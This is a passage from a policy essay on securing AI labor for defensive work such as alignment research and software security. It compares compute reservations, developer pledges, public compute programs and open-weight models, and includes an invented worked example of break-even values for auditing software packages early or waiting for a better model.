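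A reservation is easiest for the developer to fulfill if the defender signs it early. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so with that much notice it could order extra chips for the defender. If the defender waits until the critical period has begun, the chips have to come from research or other customers. Developers may also become less willing to sell as that period goes on.

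Wiblin suggested that company leaders who worry about AI's effects might be very happy to receive a finished plan for using their compute on society's other problems. Cotra was less sure. The companies would have some incentive to help, but they could also use the AI labor to make products people will pay for, or to gain power for themselves. A funder would therefore do better to negotiate while the companies still want its business than to count on their goodwill later.

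### AI labor that developers set aside

Developers themselves could also reserve AI labor for defense by pledging a fraction of everything their models can produce to alignment research, policies for governing AI, and protective technology such as better cybersecurity and biosecurity. The amount of labor reserved would grow as the developer got more chips and its models became more capable. OpenAI's promise of 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, by contrast, covered a fixed amount of compute.

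A developer could write the pledge into its charter, or let a separate body with a safety mandate decide how to use the reserved share. The second option would suit outside defenders better, because they could apply to people whose job is to reduce risk, instead of competing with customers and researchers for the same chips.

A company that keeps such a pledge may fall behind one that makes none. Suppose two developers are level and one moves 5% of its research capacity to defense. If progress is proportional to capacity, that developer will be about 18 days behind after a twelve-month critical period. If it moves 25%, it will be three months behind. Even the 5% pledge would use up more than half of a one-month lead, and the true gap could be larger, because leads grow when AI speeds up its own development. Diverting AI labor from serving customers instead would avoid slowing research but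 would reduce revenue.

Each company might therefore be willing to give 5% if its rivals did the same, but unwilling to go first. They could agree on a common share through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, although Cotra's antitrust worry about joint compute contracts would probably apply here too. A company could also pledge on the condition that named rivals make the same pledge. This would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, but if any of those rivals refused, defenders would get nothing.

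So far, developers have mostly given outsiders credits and money, in amounts they chose themselves, such as the credits for Project Glasswing. OpenAI is also contributing about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The fund has more than £27 million and supports 60 projects in eight countries. The institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers. Having a government institute run the fund partly settles who should decide how to use a developer's contribution. But OpenAI's contribution equals only a little over an hour of its planned compute spending for 2026.

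### Public compute

Governments could give defenders chips that no company can take back. Britain has gone furthest toward this with the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers for researchers and companies. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. A GH200 is roughly as powerful as an H100, so OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute as Isambard-AI at the end of 2025.

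A second machine, Dawn in Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel chips. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Zenith, a newer machine, instead. In August 2026 Zenith was still in early access and closed to ordinary projects, according to Cambridge RCS, the university's research computing service. The government has promised to expand AIRR at least 20-fold by 2030. If that expansion is measured from Isambard-AI, a 20-fold increase would give AIRR the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s, or 6% of what OpenAI had in 2025.

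AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to deliver benefits there. Small companies can get up to 20,000 chip-hours over three months for early work on AI products, enough to run nine chips continuously. Researchers new to AI supercomputers can get 10,000. A nonprofit that needs 64 chips for three months would use about 140,000 chip-hours. Only the larger schemes offer that much, and they have deadlines. Sovereign AI, a government program for start-ups, offers another route, but only to a few companies it considers strategically significant.

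The largest scheme of 2026 offered 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, with up to 1.4 million for a single project. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have supplied the full 8 million in under five hours. The UK government's *AI open access call* names six priorities, including fusion energy, medical research and quantum technology, but not AI safety. Some alignment research might qualify as the development of new algorithms, and some biodefense as medical research. Applicants review one another's proposals, and the organizers choose partly at random among the strong ones, so even an excellent defensive project could be rejected by chance.

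A large award would still be very useful for the right kind of work. At four chip-hours per hour of human work, 1.4 million chip-hours would provide 350,000 hours of AI labor, or about 175 years of one person's full-time work. That could support a huge search for known kinds of software flaws. But the scheme is for research and development, so a hospital that just wants to check its own systems probably wouldn't qualify.

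AIRR awards are made in chip-hours, so unlike grants of money, they provide the same amount of computing even if rents triple. The Alignment Project also offers researchers £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). At October's H100 rent, that would pay for a thousand chips for about 100 days, but if rents tripled it would last only about a month. However, the government can pause AIRR users' access to make room for high-priority projects and urgent national needs. In the critical period, this rule could give a defensive project priority or interrupt its work, depending on what officials consider urgent.

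The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation, aims to give researchers access to AI tools. One of the machines that will support it is Nexus at Georgia Tech, which the foundation backed with $20 million. At least 90% of its capacity will go to scientists and engineers across the country after peer review, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine, robotics and energy*. The expected uses listed in the article include drug discovery, robotics and energy research, but not AI safety. OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 works out to about $20 million every three and a half hours.

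California's CalCompute is still a plan. A 2025 law calls for a public computing cluster that advances AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". That part of the law takes effect only once the state provides money, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A 14-member group is supposed to deliver a design by January 1, 2027, including a way to decide who may use the cluster. As of May 2026, the legislature had not provided the money and nobody had appointed the group's members, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. The coalition, under the name CalCompute, has asked donors for about $13,700 to write its own report, which it hopes will persuade the legislature to fund the cluster.

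| Resource | Size | Who can use it | Place of AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIRR, UK | 5,448 GH200 chips in its largest machine | UK researchers and companies | Not a named priority |
| Nexus, one of the machines for NAIRR | $20 million of federal funding | US scientists and engineers, after peer review | Not among the expected uses |
| CalCompute, California | Not built | Undecided | Part of its legal purpose |
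| OpenAI, end of 2025 | About 1.74 million H100 equivalents | OpenAI's staff and customers | Share unpublished |

A government that wanted public compute for the critical period could now reserve part of a machine for defensive work and approve its users. That would cost far less than trying to match a developer's chips. But the users could run only their own models and open-weight ones unless a developer agreed to let its models run there.

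### Open-weight models as a fallback

Once a defender has downloaded an open-weight model, no developer can withdraw it, cap its use or make it refuse security work. Alignment researchers can also examine and change its parameters, which their developers don't allow with Claude or GPT. But open-weight models are behind the frontier. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks in July.

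The lag is harmless for work that today's open-weight models can already do. For example, a defender who wants to remove known kinds of flaws from old code can start now. If the work needs an ability that only the newest models have, the defender has the time between the first model with that ability and the arrival of the danger, minus the lag.

| Time from first capable model to danger | Time left with a 4-month lag | Time left with a 7-month lag |
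| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | none | none |
| 6 months | 2 months | none |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |

A five-month audit would be easy to finish within two years, even if it had to wait four to seven months for a capable open-weight model. With only one year, a seven-month wait would leave no slack, and with six months the audit would be late even after a four-month wait. If an open-weight model takes four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, it would do so between early August and early November 2026. Small teams could apply for a Mythos model on October 6, so the open-weight alternative might have arrived anywhere from about two months before that date to a month after it.

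The lag may be longer in the critical period. If it is measured from a model's public release, it leaves out the weeks or months when only the developer's staff can use the model. If AI research speeds up tenfold inside the leading companies, they would make as much progress in four months as they do in 40 months today. Open-weight developers might keep up by using AI for their own research, but they would need the chips.

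Attackers can download the same open-weight models as defenders. Those who can't get past the safeguards on Claude or GPT may first get a dangerous ability when an open-weight model catches up, which is also when defenders without frontier access get it. An attacker then needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find the flaws, repair them and wait for users to install the repairs. Defenders who rely entirely on open-weight models would have no head start, so someone with access to a frontier model would have to do defensive work for them in the months before an open-weight model catches up.

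## A worked example: one software-security project started early or late

Access delays, quotas and price changes can all affect the same project. The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real project.

Suppose a defender has to audit and repair 1,000 software packages. Today's model can handle 100 packages a month at $2,000 each. A better model will appear in a year and handle 1,000 a month at $200 each. Three months after that, attackers will have a model good enough to exploit whatever flaws remain.

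The tenfold price drop is realistic for work of a fixed difficulty. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) writes that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, although some later estimates of the rate of decline are much lower.

### Waiting with free access and with restrictions

If the defender can use the later model freely from the first day, waiting works very well. The job takes one month, finishes two months before the danger begins, and costs $200,000 instead of $2 million.

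Now suppose the developer admits this defender two months after the model appears and caps its use at 100 packages a month. Only one month is left, so the defender repairs 100 packages and the other 900 are still exposed when the attackers are ready. At that rate, the last repair comes nine months too late. Waiting succeeds only if

quota × (months before danger − access delay) ≥ number of packages.

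| Access delay | Packages per month | Repaired in time | Still exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 months | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| None | 100 | 300 | 700 |
| 2 months | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 3 months or more | Any number | 0 | 1,000 |

The two-month delay does no harm by itself, but it leaves no spare time. If users also need a month to install the repairs, a defender with the two-month delay protects nobody in time, however large its quota.

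A higher price is a much smaller problem for the defender. If the later model costs five times as much as expected, each package costs $1,000, which is still half of today's price. With unrestricted access, the defender can repair all the packages for $1 million. Waiting would cost more than starting now only if the later price were more than ten times what was expected.

This assumes that the defender has kept enough money. If it set aside only $200,000, the fivefold price rise would leave it able to repair just 200 packages. But a defender can save money for later, which it can't do with months of access. Much of the case for waiting therefore still holds when scarcity raises the price, while delays and quotas can remove that case completely.

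Withers gives a reason to worry more about price than the example suggests. The best models do better when they run for longer, so the cost of a thorough search grows with the amount of code. If finding the most difficult flaws took $20,000 of computation per package, an attacker could pick one package and search it for that sum, but the defender would need $20 million to cover all 1,000. Price would then be this defender's main obstacle, even with unlimited access.

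### How valuable a package has to be

The defender has to decide before it knows what access it will get. Suppose there is a 50% chance of free access and a 50% chance of the two-month delay with the quota of 100. For one of the 900 packages that would be exposed in the bad case, let V be the dollar value of protecting it in time.

Repairing it early protects it for certain and is worth

V − 2,000.

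Waiting protects it only if access is free, and is worth

0.5 × (V − 200) = 0.5V − 100.

Early repair is better when

V − 2,000 > 0.5V − 100,

0.5V > 1,900,

V > 3,800.

So early repair pays if protecting the package in time is worth more than $3,800. That is a low threshold for important software: if a break-in would do $1 million of damage, the repair only has to lower the chance of one by 0.38 percentage points. This assumes that the defender spends nothing on a package it can't protect in time. If the defender would repair the package late anyway, for $200, the threshold falls to $3,600.

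With a probability p of free access, the break-even is

V = (2,000 − 200p) ÷ (1 − p).

| Chance of free access | Break-even value of protecting one package |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $2,000 |
| 25% | $2,600 |
| 50% | $3,800 |
| 75% | $7,400 |
| 90% | $18,200 |
| 99% | $180,200 |

A defender who is almost sure of free access should therefore wait with all but its most valuable packages.

The defender also has options between doing everything now and doing nothing, because today's model will presumably still be on sale when the later one appears. If access to the later model is restricted, the defender can use today's model to repair 300 packages in the three months before the danger, while the later model repairs another 100.

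| Plan | Expected cost | Expected number protected in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait, and use only the later model | $110,000 | 550 |
| Wait, and fall back on today's model if access is restricted | $410,000 | 700 |
| Repair 600 early, then fall back if necessary | $1.55 million | 1,000 |
| Repair 900 early, and leave 100 for the later model | $1.82 million | 1,000 |

With the fallback, only 600 packages need an early start, and the defender can delay that start until six months before the later model appears. The third plan costs $1.14 million more than the second and protects 300 more packages on average, which is again $3,800 per additional package. But the fallback requires the defender to know the release date and to learn the terms of access immediately. A defender who can't predict the date has reason to begin sooner.

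### Why scarcity moves value to earlier work

If the defender is certain to have AI labor later, the only benefit of an early repair is protection before the danger arrives. An early repair also keeps the software from being left unrepaired if the defender might not get that labor. The less likely the defender is to get access in time, the more of the work it should do with the labor it already has.

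The 1999 calculation by Gottbrath and colleagues leaves this out because the astronomers cared only about when a computation finished. They had no deadline, and anyone with money could buy a new computer the day it went on sale.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that market forces or better technology will often swamp an attempt to speed up a useful application of AI. Even a temporary advantage can be worthwhile, though, if it comes at a crucial time. In the restricted case, the later model eventually repairs all 1,000 packages, so after a year both defenders have reached the same result. The benefit of starting early comes entirely in the nine months when attackers could have exploited the packages still waiting for repair.

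### Early labor is scarce too

An early repair may cost more than $2,000, because people have to check and release it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. If the staff time behind one early repair would have been worth another $2,000 elsewhere, the break-even rises from $3,800 to $7,800. Ord would count recruiting and training among the better uses of that time, since they increase the labor available later.

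However, the same people will also be scarce later. If the defender's engineers can approve only 100 repairs a month, waiting lets them protect only 300 of the 1,000 packages before the danger arrives, even with free access to the later model. If they start now, they have 15 months, enough to approve all 1,000 repairs with time to spare.

A more serious problem is that the current model may not be good enough. Mozilla had tried auditing code with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but false alarms made this impractical on a large scale. Withers cites a 2024 pilot by the US government's cybersecurity agency, which found that analysts sometimes needed substantial time to learn AI tools that might bring only a negligible improvement. A defender who had committed $2 million to AI audits at that point would probably have wasted most of it.

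A team can find out when to begin by running small trials, which take little labor. Mozilla's engineers first had Claude Opus 4.6 look for one kind of flaw while they watched in real time. They ran many copies in parallel only after it began finding real bugs.

### Repairs that need redoing

According to a statement quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Mozilla's audit of Firefox with Opus 4.6 led to only 22 security fixes, and Mythos Preview later found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser. The older model had evidently missed many vulnerabilities that attackers could have found.

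In the example, let q be the chance that an early repair is good enough to protect a package against attackers who have the better model. If the defender gets free access, it audits every package again for $200. Early repair is then worth

0.5 × (V − 2,200) + 0.5 × (qV − 2,000),

and it beats waiting when

V > 4,000 ÷ q.

The package has to be worth at least $8,000 if the chance that the repair holds, q, is 50%, and at least $40,000 if q is 10%. Opus 4.6 accounted for 22 of the 293 Firefox flaws in the comparison, or 7.5%. Using 7.5% as q would give a break-even value of about $53,000.

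That figure is only a rough guide. Mozilla had improved its tools between the two audits, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models. The protection gained also depends on which flaws are repaired, not just how many. Attackers usually have to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, so removing one can block an attack, but removing 22 may hardly slow attackers down if plenty of other combinations remain.

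Experts disagree about how many flaws there are to find. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says the defects are "finite" and defenders can "finally find them all". Withers thinks the supply is effectively inexhaustible in sufficiently complex software, at least as people write it today. If Holley is right, a defender may need only one thorough audit with a very good model, which favors waiting for that model. If Withers is right, each better model will find more flaws, and defenders will need access to every new one.

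The value of an early audit also depends on whether a stronger model finds everything that a weaker one can. If it does, the early audit adds nothing once the defender has checked the same code with the stronger model. Withers treats this as an open question, and the Firefox figures don't settle it. Other models in Mozilla's system found roughly 37 of the bugs fixed in April, and older techniques found about as many, but Mythos might have found those too if it had searched the same code.

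Some early work lasts much better than fixing single flaws. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines code from a website, several times by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties. Mozilla responded by locking those templates by default instead of fixing each case. Its engineers later found many attempts to escape by this route in the logs of their AI audits. The change had blocked all of them, so q was close to 1 for this route of attack.

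Withers recommends public funding for other changes that remove whole classes of flaws. One is translating old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Another is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a given security property, although it is hard to define "secure" precisely for a large program.

The system that runs the audits can also be reused with later models. Mozilla built its own after receiving a first batch of bugs from Anthropic in February, and says that swapping models is now "trivial". By April it had fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos found. In the example, a defender who started building such a system only when the later model appeared, and needed two months, would have one month left for the audits. With free access, that is just enough time, and any delay would leave packages exposed.

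Fixing flaws early also gives users more time to install the patches. Attackers study each published patch to learn what flaw it fixes, then attack people who haven't updated. According to Withers, this usually takes them days or weeks, but the time has been shrinking. Defenders will be tempted to install patches automatically and immediately, which is risky because a faulty update can disable the systems it should protect, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024. If a thousand patches were released in the last month before the danger, there would be little time to test them.

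### Priority and substitutes

Developers may give defenders the later model before anyone else. Withers proposes releasing powerful tools in phases, so that the owners of critical software can find and repair flaws first. A defender who gets the model a month before its release has an access delay of minus one month, which leaves four months in all for the work. A quota of 250 packages a month would then be enough to finish the example project.

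A large browser maker can reasonably expect such treatment and put its chance of free access at 90% or more, but a small hospital can't. Small security teams could not apply for a Mythos model until October 6, 2026, about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is twice the time between the later model and the danger in the example. Each defender should therefore use its own probability, and the same package can be worth repairing early for one owner and not for another.

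A rival's model could also replace the restricted one. If two developers each have an independent 50% chance of offering free access, the chance that at least one does is 75%, and the break-even rises to $7,400. The true chance is probably lower, because a chip shortage or a government order could affect both developers at once.

Open-weight models would come too late in this example, because they are about four to seven months behind the frontier and the danger arrives after three months.

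Forethought warns that investing in a useful application may just displace investment the market would have made. If, in the restricted case, there is a 50% chance that a software company will repair one of these packages in time at its own expense, the break-even for an outside defender doubles to $7,600. Outsiders should therefore start with packages that nobody is paid to maintain.

### Which work gains most from an early start

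An early start helps most when the later model can't shorten the job enough, even if people can use it freely. If a factory for protective masks takes 18 months to build, an excellent AI-written plan that arrives three months before a pandemic won't produce masks in time. This is the reasoning behind the early stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that Cotra recommended to 80,000 Hours. The chance that later AI labor will do such a job in time is close to zero, so the first row of the break-even table applies, and the work is worth starting as soon as its benefit exceeds its cost.

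Institutions can be as slow to change as factories. Cotra points out that governments face more red tape than companies when they adopt AI, and she fears that regulators will end up with "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have fast cars. An agency can fix its purchasing rules and train its staff before it knows which model it will buy. Even if AI helps draft an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, officials from both countries will still have to meet and persuade people at home.

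Work that people or current models already do well is another good candidate for an early start, because a repair made now is likely to hold. In 2007 the research organization MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" kinds of software flaw that developers could easily detect. Withers notes that most of them are still on MITRE's list of stubborn weaknesses, and that nobody needs AI to fix them. A defender gains very little by waiting for a better model to do it.

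Preparation for later AI labor is harder to judge. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* considers a model in which human understanding multiplies what AI researchers can achieve, so that experience gained today is worth ten times as much in the critical period. That gain depends on having AI labor to multiply. A researcher who spends two years learning to direct AI systems and then can't get access to them loses much of the benefit, whereas a finished repair keeps its value. Preparation can still be very valuable when access is limited. If the quota caps computation and a better auditing system halves the computation each package needs, the defender in the example can repair 200 packages in its one month instead of 100.

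Preparation that works with any model is safer. Forethought favors collecting high-quality data over building software around one model's quirks, because the next model may make that software useless. A commenter on the forum post recommends working on ways to supervise AI research, and on problems that a few years of human work could make ready for AI to take over. Better supervision would help in every field where people want to use AI they don't fully trust.

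Starting early helps least with work that later models will probably redo from scratch, such as a search for subtle flaws by a model that finds few of them. It also does little for research on how the newest models behave, since nobody can study a model that doesn't exist yet. Some packages aren't important enough to justify an early start. If protecting a package in time is worth less than $2,000, the defender should leave it for the $200 model, even if the defender is certain to get that model too late.
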